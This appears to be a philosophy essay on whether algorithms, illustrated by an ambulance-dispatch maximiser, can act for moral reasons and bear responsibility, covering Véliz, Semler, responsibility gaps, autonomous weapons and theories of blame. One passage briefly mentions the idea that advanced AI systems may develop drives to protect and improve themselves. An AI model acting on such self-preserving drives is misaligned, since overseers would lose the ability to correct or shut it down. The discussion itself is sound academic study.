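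In Nomy Arpaly's theory of moral worth, which concerns the praise or blame people deserve for particular acts, people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they act for the reasons that make it right (quoted in Véliz, 2021, *Moral zombies*). Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change because a reputation for cheating would ruin him, doesn't pass this test. Arpaly doesn't require people to know that their reasons are moral ones. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he wouldn't describe it that way.

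If an algorithm has reasons, they should at least affect what it selects. If the call handler had promised nothing, the promise-keeping version would have sent the ambulance to the crash, by 1.0 to 0.9, while the fee-maximising version would have selected the same option as before. So the two versions respond to different things. But a ticket machine responds to coins, and nobody thinks it has a reason to respect people who pay. Philosophers who deny that algorithms can act for moral reasons think this requires something beyond sensitivity to the facts, and that algorithms lack it.

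### The argument from sentience

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz imagines "moral zombies", which give to charity, respect rights, insult people and betray them just as we do, but never feel guilt, empathy or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in the limited tasks where they replace people, such as choosing between job candidates. She argues that neither moral zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents.

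1. To act for a moral reason, one must understand why it matters morally.
2. Understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone takes some experience of pain and pleasure.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So an algorithm can't value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for how much they weigh.
5. Something that values nothing can't act for moral reasons, so algorithms can't.

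The fourth step describes the dispatch algorithm well. Its value function assigns 1 to each life saved and 0.2 to a broken promise, and it would process these numbers the same way if they stood for parcels. Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them.

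She also doubts that better instructions would help, since instructions can only use proxies for what matters morally. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and the robot would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but nobody would think of some other exceptions until the robot had already got them wrong. People rely on proxies too, because nobody can observe another person's pain directly. But people know what crying is a sign of, so they can often tell when it doesn't matter.

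Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but notes that she can't prove it about rocks either. She thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe algorithms are sentient, and that sentience may require a biological body. Hardly anyone would dispute the third step for a program that multiplies a few numbers and adds them up. The main dispute is about the connection between feeling and moral reasons.

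Véliz's requirement is fairly modest, because some sense of what pain and pleasure are like is enough. Someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour. Véliz compares sentience to an internal laboratory in which we try out acts before doing them. When we imagine badly injuring someone, we remember what physical pain is like and flinch. Sentience lets us understand what the injury would mean to the other person, and it also makes us care. For the claim that it makes us care, she relies on Hume, who thought that beliefs can't motivate us without feelings.

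Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, but they can presumably still avoid hurting others because it would cause pain. Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief. That seems right, but it means that a person can understand an experience by having had a quite different one.

### Objectives that an algorithm can't question

Véliz also argues that an algorithm can't assess its objective. In the United States, algorithms find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking in the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A person in that job might wonder whether it was right to prey on these people, and resign. People can change the algorithm only by reprogramming it, not by giving it good reasons. Similarly, a killer robot can't think about the consequences of what it does and become a pacifist.

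Véliz argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, citing Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This is her reply to critics who might say that these programs aren't intelligent enough, and that a more general intelligence could reconsider its goals. A chess program can't become a philanthropist, but if it had a moral objection to chess and could act on it, it could at least switch itself off. She is also unimpressed by the suggestion that advanced systems will develop "drives" to protect and improve themselves, because a drive in this sense is a subgoal and not something the system feels.

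Her examples are programs with one narrow task, and the claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm is less obvious for language models. A user can often change a language model's answer by giving it an argument. Whether this is persuasion depends on why the answer changes, since a model that changes its answer in response to good and bad arguments alike isn't responding to reasons. In the simpler case of the dispatch algorithm, new facts can change its estimates, but it can't process an argument that it shouldn't count fees.

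### Psychopaths and groups

Psychopaths seem to both support and threaten Véliz's argument. They are often intelligent and can report what other people think is right, but they lack guilt and sympathy. Some philosophers therefore think that they can't appreciate moral reasons and aren't full moral agents. This suggests that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so sentience isn't enough either, and moral agency may depend on something else instead.

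Véliz answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Moral agents may also need moral emotions, but something that feels nothing can't feel guilt or compassion. She mentions evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that they may be less sentient than other people. This evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't show that feeling less pain makes someone callous.

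Semler thinks the example of psychopaths doesn't show that moral agents must share other people's feelings. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing their own behaviour in general. Neither explanation makes shared feelings a requirement for moral agency. Since philosophers disagree about what psychopaths lack, it is risky to draw conclusions about machines from them.

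A critic of Véliz, writing in French, disputes her claim that moral agents must be sentient, using groups as a counterexample. A philosophy department can want to attract good researchers, and a company or a state can be guilty of a moral wrong, but none of them has feelings of its own. The critic applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups and credits the department with its own beliefs and desires. Some philosophers object that "the department wants" is only a way of talking about what its members want. The critic replies that we can't work out what a group believes by adding up its members' beliefs. If every member held the same opinion but never mentioned it to the others, it is doubtful that it would be the group's opinion.

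Even if groups are agents in their own right, they consist of people who can feel. Semler notes that defenders of a consciousness requirement can say that the members' consciousness makes group agency possible. A dispatch algorithm has no such members. Another claim in the French critique is that acting in conformity with a moral reason is enough, provided a rational observer can interpret the act that way. By this standard, an observer who knew about the promise could credit the fee-maximising algorithm with keeping it. The standard therefore seems to lose the distinction between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reasons, which is the subject of Véliz's argument.

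### Moral agency without feeling

Semler keeps that distinction but denies that a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience of any kind. This is broader than sentience because it includes experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Semler goes through the capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that something could have each one without being conscious.

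Semler argues that the desires and intentions behind action, like Kaitlyn's belief, needn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker so she can write on a whiteboard without having any feeling about the marker.

It is harder to show that a maximiser could have moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately, and plausibly also flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Semler argues that even without experiencing pain, something could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like, and what it did know would be enough for it to know its obligations.

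The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, comparing moral emotions to colour vision. He imagines a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw many of the same conclusions about colours as sighted people, but he thinks she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that she can learn that people find blue calming, and even why they do. In any case, it would be odd to say she doesn't have the concept of red at all.

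The next condition is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a quick path, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slow one, on which he would injure nobody. He needs to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick path, and be able to decide differently if the facts change. Semler thinks a nonconscious agent could do all of this. It could learn from a report that someone was in pain, and if it believed that helping was right and wanted to do what was right, it would help for a moral reason. Feelings often make people quicker and better at this, but they can also mislead. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that weapons without fear or frustration might behave more ethically than soldiers.

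The dispatch algorithm has some of this capacity, since it changes its selection when the crash victims' chance falls below 0.45. It is harder to tell whether it treats survival as a reason. Semler says that an agent treats information as a reason if the information features "as a reason" in its evaluation of possible actions, but this doesn't explain what featuring as a reason involves. If the information only has to affect the ranking, the algorithm treats survival as a reason, but the fee-maximising version treats money as a reason in the same way.

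This may be why Semler also requires moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook and give every consideration its proper weight without understanding any of it. Semler follows Alison Hills in describing understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words, and work from reasons to conclusions and back again in similar cases. The dispatch algorithm can do almost none of this. A language model can produce explanations of why something is wrong, but they may not determine its choices.

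None of Hills's abilities seems to require feeling. Véliz would say that an agent with these abilities only appears to understand unless it has some experience to build on. Semler doubts that people build on their own experience in this way. Having been sad doesn't give Mel an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent the suggestion that it does. We also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

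These examples show that understanding doesn't require a matching experience, but they leave open whether it requires some experience, because Mel and the people who worry about octopuses have felt other things. Semler accepts this and asks defenders of the consciousness requirement to explain what a little experience of suffering adds to the knowledge that suffering is bad.

One possible answer is that pain is bad largely because of how it feels. An agent that had never felt anything would have to take this on trust, as someone without a sense of taste must when told that a meal is delicious. It could know that pain is bad, how strongly people want to avoid it, and what relieves it, but it would know only from others about the feature that makes hurting people wrong. Semler could say that this needn't make the agent's decisions any worse, but Arpaly's account also concerns the reasons behind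 those decisions. The answer works less well for other moral reasons, since an agent that didn't know what pain feels like could still understand why it is unfair to let someone jump a queue.

Semler also considers Véliz's view that only feeling makes us care. Most philosophers reject the theory that people act only to get pleasure and avoid pain, and accept that some people help others for the others' sake. Semler argues that a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

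Semler argues about what is possible in principle, says that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and calls the claim that something could have it partly speculative. Some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately, but Semler doesn't claim that this means they possess them, and expects the necessary capacities to be difficult to build. On this view, cash machines and simple chatbots aren't moral agents, and neither is the dispatch algorithm. Véliz agrees that the dispatch algorithm isn't a moral agent, so the two disagree only about whether its lack of feeling is the reason.

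### Judgement and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reach a similar conclusion to Véliz in a 2015 article about autonomous weapons. The first of their two arguments, which *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) calls the anti-codifiability objection, assumes that designers would have to program a weapon to replicate human moral judgement. Purves and his colleagues don't think that anyone can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. They point out that some philosophers who accept moral theories agree. Hooker, for example, holds that people need sensitivity and imagination to see whether a moral rule applies.

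A maximiser follows a single rule that is easy to write down, but deciding what the rule should count still takes judgement. Suppose the lone patient has signed a refusal of all emergency treatment. A human dispatcher would see that this matters even if nobody had told him about such refusals, while the algorithm would still count her as a life it could save. Its designers could add an entry for refusals, but that remedy has the same weakness as the exception for vaccinations.

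Semler replies that this objection applies to one way of programming machines, not to nonconscious agents in general, which needn't follow a rulebook. The reply seems fair, particularly for systems that learn from examples. But it doesn't answer the objection for the dispatch algorithm, which follows a formula its designers wrote.

The second argument applies even if machines might one day judge as well as people. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a reply to Purves and his colleagues, describes their view that such weapons would still be morally impermissible because they couldn't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Purves and his colleagues compare the weapon to two soldiers who obey all the rules of a just war. One hates the enemy's ethnic group and has joined the army to kill its members. The other is a sociopath who is completely unmoved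 by the harm he does. We would be uneasy about sending either, even if they behaved exactly as good soldiers do. A machine is as indifferent as the sociopath, though it doesn't share the racist's hatred.

On the theories they consider, an agent takes something as a reason only if the agent has a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of an act, or if it strikes the agent as salient when thinking about the act. They claim that artificial intelligence can't have either attitude. Purves and Jenkins later tied the point to consciousness in an article with Brian Talbot, but Semler complains that Purves and Jenkins never explain why consciousness is necessary. The example of the soldiers doesn't show why, since both soldiers are conscious.

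Even if the argument is right about what machines lack, it may not be a good argument against using them. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reason but might not. An ambulance service could likewise prefer software with no motives to a dispatcher who might favour his cousin's street. Purves and his colleagues accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Neither side claims that the machine has moral reasons of its own.

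### Reasons of one's own

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with Semler that moral agents needn't be conscious, but thinks they must be autonomous as well as responsive to moral reasons. Gudmunsen also thinks they must have intentional states such as beliefs, but defines these by their function, as many philosophers do for groups, and thinks many artificial systems already have them.

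The argument against a consciousness requirement is that people are good at telling who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One response is that we do know that other people are conscious. Gudmunsen therefore limits the claim to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. This is a weaker answer to a second response, that a concept can have a condition nobody is able to check. People used the word "gold" competently for centuries without being able to check atomic numbers, though something still had to have the right atomic number to be gold. We also have little practice at identifying non-human moral agents, so it is hard to know how good at it we are.

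The autonomy requirement matters more for existing machines. Gudmunsen argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many such systems would depend on moral deference, taking somebody else's word for what is right. Designed systems also generally lack autonomy, although some special kinds of design might avoid this. Gudmunsen concludes that no artificial agent is yet a moral agent, and that the most promising way to make one would be to let artificial organisms evolve.

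The dispatch algorithm is an extreme case of deference, because it takes every value it uses from its designers. People also get most of their values from others, but they can later examine those values against their other beliefs and drop some of them. So Gudmunsen's requirement of autonomy partly overlaps with Véliz's complaint that an algorithm can't question its objective, though the two disagree about sentience.

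### Whether consequentialism sets a lower bar

These objections apply to algorithms in general, but maximisers may have a defence if consequentialism is true. Suppose, as one version of consequentialism holds, that an act is right because it offers more expected welfare than any alternative. On Arpaly's account, someone who does the right thing then deserves praise if she does it because of the extra expected welfare. A maximiser with an accurate measure of welfare would select an option only because it offered the most expected welfare, so it would respond to the feature that makes the act right.

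Neither Véliz nor Semler makes this argument. The article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute comes fairly close, since it claims that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic. But that claim is about which theory designers should use, and they could use a theory successfully without the machine having any moral reasons.

Other moral theories seem to require more of an agent. Kant, as Véliz describes him, holds that moral agents recognise what is right and impose its demands on themselves. Ross holds that they must judge which of several conflicting duties is strongest on a particular occasion, and he offers no formula for this. A program that compares totals doesn't seem close to doing either, though it may not need to if consequentialism is correct.

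The argument also has an odd implication for Railton's Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her and not because this maximises welfare. On a strict reading of Arpaly's account, the maximiser would deserve moral praise and Juan would not. A consequentialist can partly answer this by saying that his wife's welfare is part of the general good, so Juan does respond to part of what makes his act right. But a theory of praise that even comes close to ranking an algorithm above a loving husband is probably incomplete.

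Responding to a feature isn't the same as understanding it. A pacemaker sends a pulse when the heart pauses for too long, and the pulse is a good idea because a long pause is dangerous, but nobody thinks the pacemaker acts for a moral reason. The maximiser does more than this, because it compares how much welfare each option would produce. But it would compare numbers of goats in the same way, so its concern with welfare, if "concern" is the right word, consists entirely in which numbers somebody put into it.

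A defender could say that the same is true of people. If brain surgery made a woman care only about goats, she might still reason about means and ends as well as before, but this wouldn't show that she had never cared about people. That is correct, but the example assumes that she cared before the operation, and the dispute is about whether the algorithm has anything like care. Huckleberry Finn's case doesn't settle this either. It suggests that the maximiser needn't classify welfare as a moral reason, but Arpaly gives Huck credit because he sees Jim as a person and cares what happens to him.

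Sentience may matter more under hedonistic utilitarianism than under other moral theories. On this theory, only pleasure and pain matter morally in themselves, and an unfeeling maximiser can't know either at first hand. A machine built to respect fairness or promises would be missing less. Véliz's objection is therefore strongest under hedonistic utilitarianism, even though that theory looked like the easiest for a machine to follow.

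Being unable to abandon an ultimate aim doesn't rule out acting for moral reasons, so the other reply to the argument, that a maximiser can't be persuaded because its objective is fixed, doesn't succeed. A convinced human utilitarian also has one ultimate aim. She will listen to evidence about which charity saves more lives, and a maximiser will adjust its estimates in response to the same evidence. She may never listen to an argument that suffering doesn't matter, but it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't help people for moral reasons. If anything, we would worry more about someone whom a clever argument could make cruel.

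The utilitarian can still do things that the algorithm can't. She can explain why she counts lives and not fees, consider objections, and be troubled by the case of the doctor who kills a patient for his organs. She can also refine her view of what welfare is, or decide that utilitarianism is wrong. But Hills includes most of these abilities in understanding, so the complaint about persuasion depends largely on the complaint about understanding.

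Consequentialism seems to require less of a machine in one respect. If only welfare matters, the machine has to respond to only one kind of consideration, while on Ross's view it would also have to respond to promises, gratitude and several others. But consequentialism doesn't make it any easier for a machine to treat welfare as a reason. And anyone who thinks promises matter in themselves will say that a welfare-maximiser tracks only part of what makes acts right.

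### Building reasons into a learning machine

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, proposes a machine that works from several moral reasons instead of one moral score. She argues that designers who teach morality through rewards commit themselves to consequentialism and can use only theories they can rewrite in consequentialist form. They also give up direct control over how the machine resolves moral conflicts, because it chooses whichever option has the higher total reward. Designers who use fixed rules commit themselves to a duty-based theory instead. People usually make moral decisions without settling which theory is true. They notice reasons and decide which matter more, and Dargasz wants machines to do something similar.

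Her example is a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about on the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the water if it collides with them. People sometimes fall in by accident too, and they drown unless the robot rescues them. With a reward system, the designers would give the robot points for rescues and subtract points for pushing people in. Dargasz's robot has a list of default rules, which are rules that hold unless a more important one overrides them:

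- If someone is drowning, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them in.

The robot checks which of these conditions are true, works out its obligations, and sets the delivery aside if necessary. Different parts of the system carry out different obligations. A technique called shielding blocks actions that would push someone in, while the robot learns to perform rescues through ordinary reinforcement learning.

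The robot can learn these rules instead of starting with them. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. The judge can also teach it which rule takes priority when somebody on the bridge is blocking the way to somebody in the water. Dargasz built a working version in a simulation, with a program acting as the judge. She reports promising first results, in which the robot learned reasons from feedback and kept to the obligations it derived from them. She also reports limitations in the design.

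A potential problem with a fixed priority is that it doesn't take probabilities into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rushing across would certainly save the drowning person but has a 0.3 chance of knocking the other person in to drown, and that waiting for the bridge to clear has a 0.5 chance of being too late. If each death counts as −1, rushing scores −0.3 and waiting −0.5, so a maximiser rushes. If the chance of knocking someone in rises to 0.7, it waits. A robot that always puts rescue first rushes in both cases. Dargasz values this consistency because morally insignificant changes shouldn't alter what the robot does, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in the chance of killing someone is morally significant. She lists using expected outcomes to set priorities as a topic for future work.

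The design partly answers Véliz's point about persuasion. Someone can tell the robot that it overlooked a reason, and it will behave differently afterwards without anyone rewriting its code. But this is correction more than persuasion, because the robot can't assess what the judge tells it. If the judge taught it that deliveries take priority over rescuing drowning people, it would learn that too, so it still depends on what Gudmunsen calls moral deference.

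The argument from sentience still applies to this design. For this robot, "someone is drowning" is an item on a list, ranked rather than weighted, and Véliz's description of an algorithm's values covers both kinds of list. Dargasz accepts that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense. She argues only that the robot's actions are morally justifiable if good enough reasons support them, which could be true even if the robot didn't understand those reasons.

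A reason-based dispatcher would still have a practical advantage over dispatchers that maximise a score and output only an address. A dispatcher built on Dargasz's plan could report that it chose the lone patient because of the promise, and its designers could check that report against the rule it applied.

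## Whether an algorithm can be held responsible

If the algorithm sends the ambulance to the crash and the lone patient dies, her family may want someone to answer for it. A program that reports which rule it applied can give them an explanation, but they can't get a sincere apology or compensation from it. Whether they could sensibly blame it depends on what responsibility requires and what blame is for.

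### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders, who count some mindless programs as moral agents, separate two things that most people run together. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is morally accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. To be morally responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states, such as meaning to do harm. (This usage is unusual. Watson and Véliz call someone accountable if she must answer to others for her conduct, which is closer to what Floridi and Sanders call responsible.)

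Dogs can be accountable in this sense without being responsible. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life, though to the dog the work is only a game. Oedipus likewise was the source of evils he was not responsible for, since he killed his father and married his mother after doing his best to avoid both.

Floridi and Sanders suggest that engineers can still censure an accountable program by modifying it, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it without keeping a copy. They compare these measures to correcting, isolating and executing a human being. If the dispatch algorithm had the timer and nightly updates that would make it an agent under their conditions, it would be accountable for its choices, and the service could censure it in any of these ways.

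Floridi and Sanders say their critics confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating it. Véliz replies that morality is about evaluation from the start, so identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. If nobody could praise or blame it, its good results would be like the sun's when it happens to shine at the right moment.

Floridi and Sanders can reply that parents judge what a small child does long before they hold the child responsible. "That was unkind" is a moral remark, and it can be true of something a two-year-old did. But parents talk like this partly because they expect the child to grow into someone who can answer for herself. Dogs are a better example for their view, since a dog will never be able to answer for itself, but people respond to a bad dog by training or restraining it. If there is no prospect of a program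 answering for what it did, calling it "accountable" seems to mean little more than that it was an important cause and that someone should change it.

This disagreement has practical consequences. Véliz thinks the main reason to ask whether algorithms are moral agents is to know whom to turn to when something goes wrong. If people blame the program, those who designed, commissioned, ran and audited it may escape blame, and will have less reason to be careful next time. Floridi and Sanders consider it an advantage of their view that people don't always have to find a responsible human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports a similar argument to Véliz's from Deborah Johnson, who says that computers would do nothing without the people who design, install and run them, and that treating a program as an independent moral agent draws attention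 away from those people.

The history of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gives some support to Véliz and Johnson. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, which contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, but Leveson and Turner, who analysed the incidents, also found inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability, and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them and missed an overdose setting. Censuring the program, or even correcting its errors, would have left most of these problems in place.

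Floridi and Sanders's definitions are compatible with blaming the people too. Véliz worries about what would happen if the idea of accountable machines became widely accepted. Whether it would make the makers of those machines less careful is an empirical question that neither side can settle by argument.

### Harms that nobody could control

Perhaps none of an algorithm's makers deserves blame for the harm it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses of moral responsibility require that a person helped to cause the outcome and had some control over it, could know and consider the possible consequences, and chose freely. So many people contributed to the Therac-25 accidents that it is hard to say who was to blame for what, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Still, many of them could have acted differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias,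 2004) describes a more troubling possibility, in which everyone did their job properly and nobody had enough control to be held responsible for the result.

Matthias begins with how responsibility for an ordinary machine passes from its manufacturer to its operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. The same is true of simple things that need no manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

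Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that chooses its route using stored images of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that led it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was suitable and had no bugs. The decision depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. In another of his examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks that because such machines learn by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable features of the design rather than defects in the product.

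A responsibility gap arises when we would normally hold someone responsible for a harm, but no human had enough control or knowledge for that to be fair, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

The hand-written dispatch algorithm doesn't create much of a responsibility gap, because its designers can read its rule and its value function and work out where it will send the ambulance for any set of estimates. Matthias distinguishes systems that store their knowledge as explicit symbols, which people can inspect and correct, from neural networks, which people can only test from outside.

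A gap is more likely when the algorithm learns, like the version that updates nightly from hospital records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that roadworks have recently delayed ambulances in one district, so more crash victims there have died. The program lowers their estimated chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.44, which is enough to make it choose the lone patient over a crash with two victims. When the roadworks end, the true chance returns to 0.5, but the program now sends fewer ambulances to crashes in that district, so it gets few records that would correct its estimate. Each time it wrongly chooses the lone patient, the expected number of lives saved is 0.1 lower. Nobody chose this result, and the mistake isn't in any single line of code.

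An experienced engineer might still have seen it coming, because programs that influence the data they learn from are a familiar problem. If the designers should have foreseen it, they were careless, and there is no responsibility gap. What people should foresee also changes over time. The Stanford entry describes a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment, and it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Few people had experience with worms then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Some responsibility gaps may close in the same way, as people learn what to expect from a new kind of machine.

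Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally count as a war crime. In his example, a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. A maximiser might do this if its value function gave enemy lives no weight. The programmers may have taken every reasonable precaution and warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it didn't determine what it would attack. Sparrow thinks nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer in a way that we would find morally compelling. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, since we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for their deaths.

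Sparrow thinks that building a weapon that could suffer wouldn't help. The point of using robots is to avoid putting soldiers at risk, and such a weapon would only replace the soldiers with something else whose suffering matters.

### Whether designers and users remain responsible

People can be responsible for putting a machine to use even if they no longer control its particular choices. The owner of a badly trained dog can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows it may bite someone if he lets it loose in a playground. The same reply applies to one of Matthias's own examples, in which a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. The manufacturer might not have predicted the gallop, but it could surely have predicted that a robot free to change how it moves might hit someone, and it could have limited the robot's speed.

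Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. The distinction seems correct, but responsibility for the sale may often be enough for the victims, who can at least complain that someone exposed them to a danger without good reason.

Sometimes there is a good reason why nobody is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Zac Cogley discusses in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, treat autonomous weapons like other engineered products. An army may use them if they put non-combatants at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as technology allows. Suppose engineers correctly design a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000. Nobody is to blame, and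 nobody has acted unjustly. An ambulance service could say the same about a learning dispatcher that makes occasional mistakes but saves more people than its staff did. On this view, some apparent responsibility gaps are ordinary accidents, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the costs of accidents through insurance and taxation.

Cogley objects that this reasoning would excuse people too. If an army trained a battalion so well that it met both conditions, and one of its soldiers still committed a war crime, we would blame the soldier. He can choose to exceed the limits of his mission, and Cogley thinks a sufficiently autonomous weapon could do the same. The objection works only for machines that choose as soldiers do, and it is far from clear that a dispatch algorithm chooses that way.

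Having a supervisor approve every decision would be a simpler way to keep people responsible, but the supervisor could approve decisions without understanding them. The Stanford entry mentions American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully knowing how the algorithm calculated them. It also describes the US warship *Vincennes*, which had an advanced system for tracking aircraft. In 1988 its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby ships had identified the plane correctly, but they didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because their captains assumed its system had given the crew better information. Similarly, a supervisor who sees only the address chosen by the dispatch algorithm can stop a dispatch but has little basis for judging whether it is a bad one.

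Alternatively, someone could volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. Sparrow, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), objects that holding the commanding officer responsible would sometimes mean making her answer for actions she had no control over. This objection is weaker if she has agreed to it, but agreeing to answer for something doesn't make anyone guilty of it. A woman who promises to pay for whatever her neighbour breaks will owe the money, even though she hasn't broken anything. Cogley similarly complains that strict liability, under which people must answer for harm even if they weren't at fault, provides someone to hold accountable but not someone who deserves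 blame.

Insurance and voluntary agreements can therefore provide compensation, and a good investigation can provide an explanation, but none of them can produce a guilty person when everyone has behaved well. Cogley reports that Danaher expects people to want one anyway, because they naturally want wrongdoers to get what they deserve. If nobody is guilty, they may pick a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. That is a good reason to prepare for the reaction, but it doesn't show that somebody must be to blame.

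### Deserved blame and useful blame

So far the assumption has been that people should blame only those who deserve it. If so, an algorithm is open to blame only if it has the capacities of a moral agent, and the arguments about understanding, autonomy and sentience apply again. Véliz adds that we blame people for bad intentions or neglect, whereas an algorithm has no intentions and, given its design and input, couldn't have acted otherwise. The second point isn't very persuasive by itself, because if every event has a prior cause that makes it inevitable, people couldn't have acted otherwise either, given their brains and circumstances.

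Some philosophers have defended blame without relying on desert, judging it like any other act by its effects. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that punishment is a way of educating people, and that asking who is responsible means asking whose motives we need to influence to prevent such acts in future. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. On his view, it makes sense to blame a boy who neglects his homework because he is lazy, since threats and encouragement may change him, but not a boy who can't do the work, because no threat would help.

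Even on this account, changing an algorithm's value function after a bad result is repair, not blame. The account seems to apply to machines because engineers who change the value function after a bad dispatch may get better dispatches later, which is the effect blame is supposed to have. But Schlick and Smart also care about how blame works. A threat gives the lazy boy something to consider the next time he decides, whereas changing the value function replaces the standard by which the algorithm decides, without adding anything for it to consider. The nearest human equivalent would be brain surgery that made the boy love homework, which nobody would call blame.

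A fine, by contrast, can change what the fee-maximising dispatcher does without changing its value function, which counts only money. The dispatcher earns 800 for attending the lone patient and 600 for attending the crash. Suppose it uses the operator's accounts to estimate what each kind of call will bring in, and a regulator starts fining the operator 300 for each dispatch that passes over the option expected to save more lives. Once the fines show up in the accounts, the program's estimate for the lone patient falls to 500, so it sends the ambulance to the crash. The fine has changed the program's estimates, just as a threat changes what the lazy boy expects. A maximiser may even respond to such treatment better than people do, since it never loses its temper or acts out of spite.

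Schlick and Smart would presumably count this as holding the program responsible, and many people would take that as a reason to reject their account. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that such theories leave out something central to blame. When we resent what someone did, we treat her as a person who owes us some consideration, not as something to manage by working out which rebuke would have the best effect. The fined program is only something to manage, so an account that doesn't distinguish it from a person who deserves resentment is probably an account of deterrence rather than blame.

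The account also allows blaming the innocent when that would be useful. An ambulance service might reassure people by publicly deleting a blameless program, while keeping the careless practices that caused the deaths.

But anyone who judges blame by its effects has to count the bad ones too. If blaming programs makes their makers careless, that is a reason not to do it, even if the programs would improve. Blaming the people who control the code will usually do more good, because they can change every copy and apply the lesson to whatever they build next. In the example, the operator had to pay the fine, and it might have told its engineers to change the program without waiting for the program to learn.

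### Machine guilt

Cogley argues that some future military robots could deserve blame, and that we could have reason to punish them. He thinks these robots are a long way off. They would need to learn from experience, since no fixed set of rules could prepare them for everything people do. They would also make mistakes, so they would need a way to learn from moral criticism.

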